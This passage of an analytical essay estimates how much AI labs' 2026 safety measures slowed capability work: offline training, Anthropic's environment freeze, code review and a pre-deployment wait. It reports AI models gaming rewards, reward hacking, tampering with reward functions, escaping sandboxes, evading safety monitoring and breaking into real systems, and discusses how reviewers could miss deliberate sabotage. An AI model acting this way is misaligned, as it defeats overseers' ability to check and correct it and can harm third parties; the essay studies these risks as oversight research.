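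This is also a kind of substitution, but the lab replaces an input instead of moving compute to another model. How much the lab loses depends on how well the copy replaces the original. For answering questions from documents, a saved page may be just as good. For an agent that has to book a flight or fill in a form, the copy must also respond to what the agent does, and someone has to build those responses and keep them up to date. Several of OpenAI's recent models are meant for agents that browse and use apps for customers. If such a model learns only from copies, it might handle unfamiliar or changing websites less well, and testing it offline would not reveal this.

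The offline rule could also have benefits. An agent that can't reach the web can't look up the answers to a training task, so its reward is better evidence of ability. Saved pages stay the same from one attempt to the next, which makes experiments easier to compare. The rule might also prevent further pauses. After July, OpenAI had reduced the connections between its training environments and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication, and two months later it had to pause training again. An eleven-day pause takes up 3 per cent of a year, so if the rule prevents one a year, it saves time overall as long as it slows frontier training by less than 3 per cent.

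OpenAI has published no estimate of the slowdown. It plans to keep the rule until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve, so the total slowdown is unknown. To estimate the yearly slowdown, OpenAI could take two copies of a weaker model that it considers safe to connect to the internet and train them with equal compute, one on live websites and the other on saved pages. It could then test both on live websites that neither had seen.

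## Anthropic's discarded training and month-long freeze

Cutting training off from the live internet does not fix tasks that reward cheating. Anthropic spent much of the spring of 2026 dealing with such faulty tasks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes what that work and the company's other safety measures required. These requirements are measured in different units, and Anthropic has not added them up.

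| When in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Published size | Missing for a total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded part of an RL run | Three days of training | The run's compute |
| April | Froze changes to production RL environments | About a month | How much progress depended on new environments |
| During the freeze | Withdrew flawed environments until fixed | Over 10% of the production mix | Hours of repair |
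| April to early summer | Moved product engineers to security and related work | About 150 people | How long each stayed |
| After the July incidents | Paused higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks | Their share of training |

### Three days of discarded training

In February, while Mythos Preview was in RL training, Anthropic found that the model had started addressing a reviewer in its answers and code comments, even when the task didn't mention one. The model had picked up the habit in environments whose prompts did mention a reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to its answers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the behaviour appeared, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn it again.

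A rollback discards all training since the fault began, so the amount lost depends mostly on how quickly someone notices the fault. A monitor that adds 5 per cent to the compute of a 60-day run uses three days' worth of compute. It saves more compute than it uses if it lets the developer catch one such fault more than three days sooner. The delay to Mythos Preview may have been longer than three days, because Anthropic also needed time to find the cause and change the environments.

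### Why review fell behind

Anthropic has built monitors for bad behaviour in RL since Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack it detected only late in training. It began with a few classifiers and progressed to an automated review of every environment before and during a run. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that the check before training found many faults in Mythos Preview's environments but missed others, and that the company had not measured how well the check worked.

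By that spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A monitor could flag an environment automatically, but a person had to decide whether the flag was right.

Review can suddenly become a bottleneck. In an invented example, a lab makes 100 environments a week, its monitor flags 15 per cent of them, and its reviewers can decide 20 cases a week, so they keep up. If production doubles, the monitor flags 30 environments a week and the backlog grows by ten each week. After three months, about 130 environments are waiting, which is more than six weeks' work. The shadow price of review was zero while the reviewers had time to spare, but it is positive now that each extra decision settles a case that would otherwise have waited.

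Reviewers also dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how often this happened. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should keep more flawed environments out. Unless the monitors also become more precise, stricter criteria will hold back more sound environments too, or take up more of the reviewers' time.

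### The April freeze

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month. The teams that owned the environments tested and repaired them, while the quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software, with an agreed specification for every reward and environment. A freeze alone would have cleared the queue only temporarily, so Anthropic also rebuilt its review process. Each repaired environment had to pass the new review before entering another training run. Staff flagged problems in over a tenth of the production mix, including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

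The month-long freeze may have set Anthropic back by less than a month, because it stopped changes to the environments and Anthropic has not said that it also stopped training on the sound ones. If new and revised environments would have supplied a tenth of that month's progress, the delay was about three days, and if they would have supplied half, it was about 15 days.

Release dates show no obvious gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated 28 May, and thezvi notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the model came six weeks after Opus 4.7. This is weak evidence, because much of the training may have finished before the freeze, and nobody outside Anthropic knows when it would otherwise have released the model. Capability scores would not reveal a short delay either. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi equates 1.5 points on the AECI, a capability index, with about a month of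 progress, so a three-day delay would lower the score on a given date by only 0.15 points.

### Reasoning exposed to the reward

The overhaul also dealt with a breach of another constraint. Anthropic tries to keep chains of thought out of the reward so that its models don't learn to hide their reasoning, but misconfigured environments had included some. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this affected around 8 per cent of training episodes for Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already exposed chains of thought to the reward in less than 0.01 per cent of Opus 4.6's episodes, mostly near the end of its training.

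Preventing the errors might have taken little work. The Redwood author estimates that noticing the larger error in the 4.6 models should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a process to catch faulty environments before training should have taken a couple of person-weeks, but calls these figures wild speculation. Redwood suggests, among other things, inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward function receives. Because the error affected 8 per cent of episodes, such a sample would contain eight affected episodes on average and would miss the error about once in 4,000 tries.

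A sample of 100 would almost certainly have missed the smaller error, since it had less than a 1 per cent chance of including even one case. For larger checks, Redwood Research proposes changing only the reasoning in an episode and testing whether the reward changes, which a developer could automate. Redwood also reports that OpenAI found its own accidental exposures by running an automated system over past training.

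Comparing a couple of person-weeks with the whole freeze would be unfair, because the freeze also fixed many other faults. But some of what Anthropic spent in April was probably due to implementing its constraints badly, and a developer that built the checks in from the start would spend less. Late repair also leaves some of the damage in place. Redwood warns that if a developer uses the affected models' reasoning as starting data for later models, those models could partly inherit the habit of obscuring their reasoning.

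### Staff time and the summer pause

Also in early April, Anthropic redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) covers this move alongside the pauses that followed the July incidents, but the move began months earlier. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer.

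This gives a rough estimate of 150 to 450 person-months. The lower figure is based on an average stay of one month, because some teams met their criteria quickly. The upper figure is based on every engineer staying for three months, from early April to about the end of June. Both figures are based on full-time work. Teams that took longer than most would raise the total. Anthropic has not published the dates on which each team returned.

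Even an exact total of person-months would be a poor measure of how much the self-improvement loop slowed. Product engineers mainly build things for customers, and the most visible loss was that product teams paused most new features. Researchers also moved from pretraining and RL to safeguards and security, but Anthropic doesn't say how many. If twenty researchers moved for two months, they would add only 40 person-months to the total, but losing them might delay the next model more than losing all 150 engineers.

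The last item in the table came after Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a pause in training of unreleased models, but Anthropic says it paused only the higher-risk RL environments used on those models. It also paused external cyber evaluations of pre-release models and, briefly, internal ones. The company told Axios it wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated spaces where agents run.

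By 31 August most RL had resumed. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for a better version of the new classifier, so part of the pause had no end date. Anthropic has not disclosed what share of its training these environments made up, or whether it moved the compute elsewhere, as OpenAI did during its restrictions on Astra, so we can't calculate how much delay the "several weeks" caused. If the paused environments normally supplied a fifth of RL progress and nothing replaced them, a four-week pause would lose between five and six days of RL progress, and less if researchers used the chips for other work.

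### Gross and net cost

All these figures are gross, meaning they count what Anthropic spent or gave up but not any improvement in its training. If a task is so broken that no attempt can succeed, every attempt earns the same reward and the model learns nothing. If a task can be passed only by cheating, the model learns to cheat. Even a developer with no interest in safety would have good reason to fix both kinds of task.

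Suppose flawed environments use 10 per cent of a lab's RL compute and teach a fifth as much per unit of compute as sound ones. Each day of training then produces

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92

of the progress it would produce with every environment repaired. If the repairs cost the lab ten days at the old rate, it loses 9.2 units of progress. It then gains 0.08 a day, so it has made up the loss after 115 days of training. From that point the net cost is negative, meaning that the constraint has sped up the work.

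The result depends heavily on how bad the flawed environments were. If they taught four fifths as much as sound ones, the lab would need 490 days to recover, and by then it might have replaced most of the environments anyway. Anthropic could estimate this fraction for its own environments but has not published an estimate.

A developer that cared only about capability would also have repaired many of the broken tasks, so neither the labour nor the gain from those repairs should be attributed to the safety constraint. It would have had less reason to keep chains of thought out of the reward, or to fix a hackable environment from which the model still learned something useful. Repairs of these two kinds are the most likely to have slowed capability work on balance. Anthropic does not break down the flagged environments by type of fault, so outsiders can't separate these repairs from ordinary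 maintenance.

Developers may be able to get some of the safety benefit with little more than a change of prompt. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, discusses an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to hack real coding environments and, at the same point, began to sabotage research and consider malicious goals. When the researchers framed hacking as acceptable during training, the model still learned to hack but did not pick up the wider misbehaviour. Anthropic calls this inoculation prompting and used it as a backup for Mythos Preview. But the model still uses compute to learn to cheat, so the developer forgoes whatever capability the model would have gained from a repaired task.

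### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

Gross costs also leave out the harm a constraint prevents. Anthropic wanted to see what a model would be like without the company's quality control, so it trained an Opus-class model (Opus is one of its lines of large models) on 80 real environments with known flaws. For each environment, either monitoring had caught a model hacking it in at least one real training run, or a quality review had found it hackable.

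Anthropic then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on that summer's incidents at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. Another language model simulated the result of every action, so no real system was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, both internal and third-party. It would tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building bioweapons when that satisfied a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task.

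Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity scenarios on the model from before this training and on several of its public models, and none misbehaved to the same degree. Anthropic concludes that substantial reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take long series of harmful actions to complete a task. It says its spring investment is a major reason why its production models are unlikely to do so.

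The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the extra training changed the model, but weaker evidence of what would have happened without quality control, because the experiment used only flawed environments, while Anthropic flagged somewhat over 10 per cent of its production mix. That mix also includes alignment training, which Anthropic found can substantially reduce reward hacking. But without checks, the flawed share would probably have grown.

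The largest gap is that Anthropic's August post gives no capability scores for the model before or after the training, and describes no matching run on repaired versions of the same 80 environments. The flawed training could have made the model worse at honest work, or better at it, since a model can also solve many hackable tasks properly. If both runs used equal compute and were scored on tests that can't be hacked, the difference in scores would show how much capability the repairs add. A developer could then estimate the compute needed to produce the same gain by other means, and subtract that amount from the cost of review and repair.

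Later findings also limit how much credit the quality control deserves. When Anthropic assessed its own incidents more fully, it could not find a single root cause in training for one of the main faults, the model's biased reasoning about whether its targets were real. That reasoning did not become more common during RL runs, which suggests that the environments didn't directly reward it. Adding more alignment environments reduced it. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved in similar ways roughly 30 per cent of the time, so careful review of environments had not made these models safe in that setting.

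Anthropic also expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance. If this is right, each new generation will need more review for the same level of safety, and a lab that doesn't expand its review capacity to match will face another backlog. The April freeze has so far been a single delay, but repeated backlogs would turn it into a rate cost.

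## Human review of AI-written research code

Anthropic's reviewers fell behind because the company was producing RL environments faster than people could check them. The same can happen with code. A lab may require a person to check AI-written code before anyone uses it, to protect the self-improvement loop from an agent's mistakes or deliberate sabotage. Even if each review takes no longer than it did before AI, the requirement can slow research far more than it used to, because the rest of the work has sped up.

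### How a small check becomes the main cost

Suppose review takes a share *h* of the time a project needs, and AI makes everything else *a* times as fast. The other work used to take 1 − *h* and now takes (1 − *h*) ÷ *a*, so

review's share of the remaining time = *h* ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *a*).

This follows from Amdahl's law, which describes how the part of a process that doesn't speed up limits how much the whole can speed up. If progress is proportional to the number of projects finished, review's share of the time is also the fraction of progress lost to the constraint, because a lab would save that fraction of its time by dropping review. The table shows the result when review originally took 10 per cent of the time.

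| Speed-up of everything else (*a*) | Review's share of the time | Overall speed-up with review | Further speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 18% | 1.8 | 1.2 times |
| 10 | 53% | 5.3 | 2.1 times |
| 50 | 85% | 8.5 | 6.6 times |

If a project takes 100 hours, including ten for human review, and AI makes the other work 50 times as fast, that work falls from 90 hours to 1.8 while review still takes ten. In the time a person needs to review one project, the agents could do the other work on five more. The review requirement is no stricter than before, but the incentive to drop or weaken it is much greater. Halving review time would have made the lab 5 per cent faster before AI, and would now make it 74 per cent faster.

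The formula probably overstates the effect at an AI company, where much of the time is spent waiting for experiments to run. If experiments took 40 per cent of the original time and agents can't shorten them, review's share stays below 20 per cent however fast the agents write. Reviewers can also read one project's code while another project's experiment is running, in which case review may cause no delay.

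*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), on how human effort scales in AI-assisted work, cites Gene Amdahl's 1967 paper on computer processors and John Gustafson's 1988 reply. Gustafson argued that people use faster machines to solve bigger problems, and that the part of the work that doesn't speed up need not grow with the problem. His argument is less reassuring for code review, because reviewers have more to read when there is more code, unless they read a smaller share of it.

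### A company that doubled its output

In rough terms, reviewers read less of the code at a mid-sized software company that *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied over 28 months. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that others can review before it is merged into the main codebase. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

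By April 2026, the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 opened in early 2025. He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI. Their main estimate, which controls for company-wide changes, is that output rose 1.46-fold. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect of AI is uncertain.

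The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and its pool of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer about doubled. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
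| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention.

The number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew faster than the percentage did, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start there were 310 at the end, and the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

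We can also use these figures to estimate how much output the company would have lost by keeping the old standard, though pull requests are a poor measure of progress. Reviewers commented on about 39 of the original 100 pull requests and 65 of the later 310. If they could comment on at most 65, keeping comments on 39 per cent would have limited the company to about 167 pull requests, 46 per cent fewer than it produced. Keeping some human review, with or without comments, on 89 per cent would have limited it to about 237, or 24 per cent fewer. Both estimates of the loss are probably too high, since developers could have used some of the time they saved writing code to review it.

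Careful review also remained slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

The usual measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. They take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence that the lost review had been unnecessary, because a merge rate means little once approval has become easier, and developers revert only the faults they notice. He and colleagues had no data on production incidents or on how easy the new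 code is to maintain.

### Help for the agent and checks on it

AI developers have automated more of their coding. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged before February 2025, and more than 80 per cent in May 2026. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it counts lines of code, but reviewers still have to read those lines. If engineers read no faster than before, reviewing that used to take 10 per cent of an engineer's day would now take 80 per cent.

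Anthropic cites Amdahl's law to explain its review bottleneck. It also expects people to switch from writing code to reviewing it once Claude's code is as good as theirs. It has not published review hours or queue lengths, so outsiders can't tell how much the bottleneck slows its research.

OpenAI reports that over six months, humans intervened at least once in more than half of its agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI presents these interventions as steering that the agents needed to succeed. A lab with no interest in safety would steer them too, so the time spent steering also belongs in a run without the safety constraint and is not time added by the safety constraint.

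The figure doesn't show how long the interventions took, or whether any of them were meant to stop an unsafe action. OpenAI could separate safety interventions from the others by recording a reason for each one. It would then need to count the reviews that people do only because a rule requires them.

Steering and review also overlap, because someone who steers an agent sees part of its work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises research showing that human involvement in AI-generated pull requests often consists of steering the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. Suppose a full review takes 30 minutes, and a researcher has already read two thirds of the code while steering. The safety rule then adds only ten minutes. When a better agent no longer needs steering, the rule adds the full 30 minutes, three times as much, even though the researcher spends less time on the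 task overall. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) describes a similar loss of oversight: programmers who accepted an AI's suggestions one at a time checked them as they went, which doesn't happen when agents work alone.

### Handing review to a model

The usual reply is that AI can speed up review too. An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. Safeguards at the time had missed those bugs, so the result is good evidence for adding the reviewer. It doesn't show whether the tool could replace human reviewers, because that also depends on whether it catches the bugs people normally catch.

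Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the code was merged, and people found the rest only later. The researchers gave the AI reviewers the original changes without telling them there was a bug. In its top five comments, the best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6 per cent of the bugs caught before merging and 64.2 per cent of those found later. Each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

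Overall, the AI reviewer caught 71.9 per cent of the bugs. The AI and human reviewers together would have caught 82.1 per cent. Dropping the humans would raise the share of missed bugs from 17.9 to 28.1 per cent, an increase of more than half. AI reviewers are improving quickly, since a model from five months earlier had caught only 47.7 per cent. These rates cover only bugs that somebody eventually found.

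A lab's own code may be harder for AI reviewers to check. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5 per cent on two large private codebases, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines alone. The reviewers also did worse on larger changes, and AI-written pull requests were larger than others at the company that He and colleagues studied.

In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do. This weakness matters more for sabotage, since an agent that wanted to hide something could write a reassuring description. The benchmark's bugs are ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't test this.

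Developers also tune these reviewers for convenience. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the one that checks every pull request inside OpenAI. They deliberately let it miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers bypass a noisy tool. By their rule, a comment is worth making if

chance it is right × saving − effort of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

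is above zero. Suppose catching a bug saves an hour, checking the comment takes five minutes and a false alarm costs another ten. The reviewer should then speak up when it is at least 21 per cent sure. If the fault is sabotage that would take 100 hours to undo, the threshold falls to 0.25 per cent, or one chance in 400. A reviewer with settings suited to ordinary bugs would say nothing about most suspicions of that kind. Part of what keeps its safety tax low is that it is a weaker safety check.

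Running several AI reviewers helps less than their individual results would suggest. Yang and colleagues combined reviews from three different models, which individually caught between 47 and 49 per cent of the bugs that people had missed before the code was merged. The combined review caught 53 per cent, compared with the roughly 86 per cent expected if the models' misses were independent, and cost more than three times as much as a single review by GPT-5.6 Sol. Another agent may have dropped some findings when it combined the reviews into one list, but the models also seem to miss many of the same bugs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found a similar overlap in reviews of scientific papers, where AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms 20.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for human reviewers.

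### Keeping people for part of the work

A lab can reserve human review for the riskiest changes. Meta does this with RADAR, which scores the risk of each change and lets an AI reviewer approve some of those with low scores. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Developers reverted these a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common.

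Much of that difference may come from how Meta selects the changes. In an example Adams and colleagues use to illustrate the risk score, flagging 10 per cent of changes catches 60 per cent of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at more than 13 times the rate of the rest, even if all changes received the same review. Meta could measure what automated review contributes by sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers and comparing the results.

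If people review only a random share *s* of the changes, and automated review takes almost no time, human review takes *s* × *h*, where *h* is the time needed to review every change. When everything else becomes *a* times as fast, *s* has to equal 1 ÷ *a* to keep human review at its original 10 per cent of total time. If everything else were 50 times as fast, people could review one change in 50.

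Reviewing a random 2 per cent of changes can reveal flaws that an agent introduces repeatedly, but will probably miss a single act of sabotage. If an agent puts the same kind of flaw into 100 changes, the sample has an 87 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it plants one backdoor in the training code, the chance is 2 per cent, and the reviewer still has to recognise it. A lab worried about sabotage would therefore want people to read every change to its most sensitive code, such as the monitors and reward functions, and a sample of the rest.

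### Testing whether the cheaper check works

A lab that replaces human review needs to know how many serious faults each method catches, but most of the figures it already has are ambiguous. Trębacz and colleagues found that 46 per cent of comments on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent led to a change in the code, compared with 53 per cent of comments on human-written ones. The reviewer might be worse at judging AI-written code, or that code might contain fewer real faults. The same underlying model also writes and reviews the code, which raises the concern that it has learned to get around its own checks. Trębacz and colleagues say there is no clean direct measurement of this.

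Planting faults in code is one way to measure how much reviewers catch. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted bugs into code and recorded whether an AI reviewer found them. Because the number of planted faults is known, the share caught is easy to calculate. For a self-improvement loop, the planted faults should include deliberate sabotage in AI-written code, accompanied by a plausible description. People should review the same changes without knowing which ones contain faults. Reviewers who mostly approve without comment may catch very little, and replacing them would then reduce safety less than the lab expects.

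Planted faults may not resemble real ones, so the lab also needs people to review a random sample of real changes without seeing the AI's comments. Suppose the people find 30 serious faults in the sample and the AI finds 40, with 24 found by both. The AI has caught 24 of the people's 30, or 80 per cent. If the two work independently, the AI has caught about 80 per cent of all the faults, so the sample contains about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50. Together they found 46, so both missed about four. If people and AI tend to overlook the same faults, the sample contains more than this estimate.

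The lab would have to repeat these tests for each new model, because a newer model may write subtler faults as well as review code better. With 200 planted faults, the lab could measure a catch rate of 80 per cent to within about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. Human reviewers would need 100 hours for their half of that test, at half an hour per change.

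## Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next

Most checks on a new model take time, including tests of whether reviewers can catch its faults. A developer can make time for them by waiting before it uses the model in its own research. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a 14-day wait of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Unlike that one-time delay, the wait applies to each new frontier model, so how much it slows research depends on how often such models arrive and how much more useful each one is than the last.

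### The terms of the wait and the delay

Anthropic will wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes this as a trial. It adds that the model can do security and safety research during the wait, once Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The rule restricts only the new model, so older models can continue doing capability research.

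Amodei presents the wait as a first step towards a speed limit on full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. He thinks even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. The wait also gives human researchers time to study the new model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen it over time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability and to let a regulator extend it. Anthropic's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long.

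Amodei wants to gain time. He calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In his previous essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to work on alignment.

The six-week delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January 2027, and Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security work is not good enough by then. Amodei says no incident, or credible concern about one, led to the decision. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from RL, pretraining and inference, to alignment, security and monitoring, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It has also found and fixed over 18,000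 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before it uses major algorithmic advances in training, it assesses whether they are safe and easy to monitor.

The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. The delay affects research much as the wait does, because staff have to keep using an older model.

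### What each wait takes from a cycle

Suppose a lab needs 90 days with its newest model to produce the next one. If all capability research stopped for 14 days, the cycle would take 104 days, and progress would slow by 14 ÷ 104, or about 13 per cent.

Anthropic's rule takes much less than this, because people and older models keep working. Say the older model gives an uplift of 1.6, meaning that research goes 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI, and the newest gives 2.0. In 14 days with the older model, researchers do 22.4 days' worth of unaided work instead of 28. The shortfall of 5.6 is about 3 per cent of the 180 that the whole cycle requires, and the newest model can make it up in 2.8 days. In general,

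days lost per cycle = length of wait × (1 − older uplift ÷ newer uplift).

Only the ratio of the two uplifts matters, so a lab with uplifts of 4 and 5 would lose the same 2.8 days. The slowdown is the days lost divided by the new length of the cycle, and it grows as cycles get shorter:

| Time needed to build the next model without a wait | Slowdown if all research stops | Slowdown if the older model keeps working |
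|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 13% | 3% |
| 60 days | 19% | 4% |
| 45 days | 24% | 6% |
| 30 days | 32% | 9% |

The last column assumes that each new model is 1.25 times as useful as the one before, however short the cycle. That is reasonable if cycles shorten because faster research produces the same improvement in less time. But a lab can also shorten its cycles by making a smaller improvement in each model. If uplift still rises from 1.6 to 2.0 every 90 days, but a new model arrives every 30 days, each is only about 8 per cent more useful than the last. The lab then loses one day per cycle to the wait, and the slowdown stays at about 3 per cent.

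Anthropic's cycles may already be shorter than 90 days. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026, which suggests an average gap of five or six weeks. However, the training runs may have overlapped, and it is unclear whether each model advanced the frontier or helped build the next.

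The slowdown also depends on what the lab would have done without the rule. If it would have spent ten days testing a new model before giving it to researchers, the rule adds only four days, and the loss in the 90-day example falls to 0.8 days per cycle. Like OpenAI's offline rule, the wait could also save as much time as it takes, in this case by preventing one 11-day pause a year.

A lab could also reduce the loss in ways that defeat the wait's purpose. The wait starts when training ends, so an unfinished checkpoint could do research before then unless the rule also covers checkpoints. A smaller model trained to imitate the new one could help with research immediately if it did not itself advance the frontier.

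Anthropic could measure the ratio of uplifts because every wait ends with a switch from an older model to a newer one. If half of its teams, chosen at random, switched on day 14 and the rest on day 28, comparing their output over those two weeks would show how much more useful the newer model was. In the 90-day example, Anthropic would lose about 1.4 more days of progress by running this test.

### Six weeks once, or a few days every cycle

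If nothing made up for the six-week delay, Anthropic's next model would arrive 42 days late. If each 14-day wait set the company back 2.8 days per 90-day cycle, it would take 15 cycles, or nearly four years, to fall that far behind. If all research stopped during each wait, it would take three cycles, or about ten months.

The longer wait that Amodei proposes for the law would slow progress more. With the same uplifts and an older model at work, a 60-day wait would lose 12 days per cycle and slow progress by 12 per cent. A 90-day wait would lose 18 days per cycle and slow progress by 17 per cent. In both cases, the recurring losses would add up to more than six weeks within a year.

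The delay may set Anthropic back by less than its full length. Mynavi News reports that small-scale internal research is continuing, so the run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. If Anthropic's compute grows fivefold a year, the company will also have about 20 per cent more compute after six weeks.

Anthropic announced the staff transfers together with a one-off delay, but the transfers could slow capability research for longer than the delay lasts. Dozens of people have left the teams that do most to make the next model more capable, and research will go more slowly until they return or Anthropic replaces them.

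Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of the American lead. Investors did not seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence of how they viewed the delay, because the essay also contained good commercial news. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell.

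Neither measure comes close to gaining the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. At a constant 3 per cent slowdown, a lab would need 33 years to fall one year behind. Even the 60-to-90-day wait would take six to nine years to cause the same delay. The 14-day wait is therefore more useful for inspecting each model, and perhaps for limiting a much faster loop, than for slowing progress at its present speed.

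### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

The uplifts of 1.6 and 2.0 are invented, but a study by METR allows a rough estimate of how much each new model adds. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed its researchers. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports their main finding, that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

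The finding draws partly on Anthropic's own capability index. Since October 2025, scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stresses that this estimate is very uncertain.

If the earlier rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 2. AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, so without that contribution the rate would be 1.2. Progress is therefore 2 ÷ 1.2, or 1.67, times as fast as it would be with only the AI help available in the earlier period. If that gain built up evenly over four 90-day cycles, each new model was about 1.14 times as useful as the last. A 14-day wait would then lose 1.7 days per cycle and slow progress by slightly less than 2 per cent. Repeating the calculation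 for METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times gives a slowdown of 0.8 to 2.6 per cent.

The wait may slow progress more than this today, because AI's contribution grew during the year and the latest step was probably larger than average. Staff reports suggest it was much larger. In informal Slack polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Taken literally, these answers imply that staff limited to the older model would lose seven days in each wait, a 7 per cent slowdown. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by as much.

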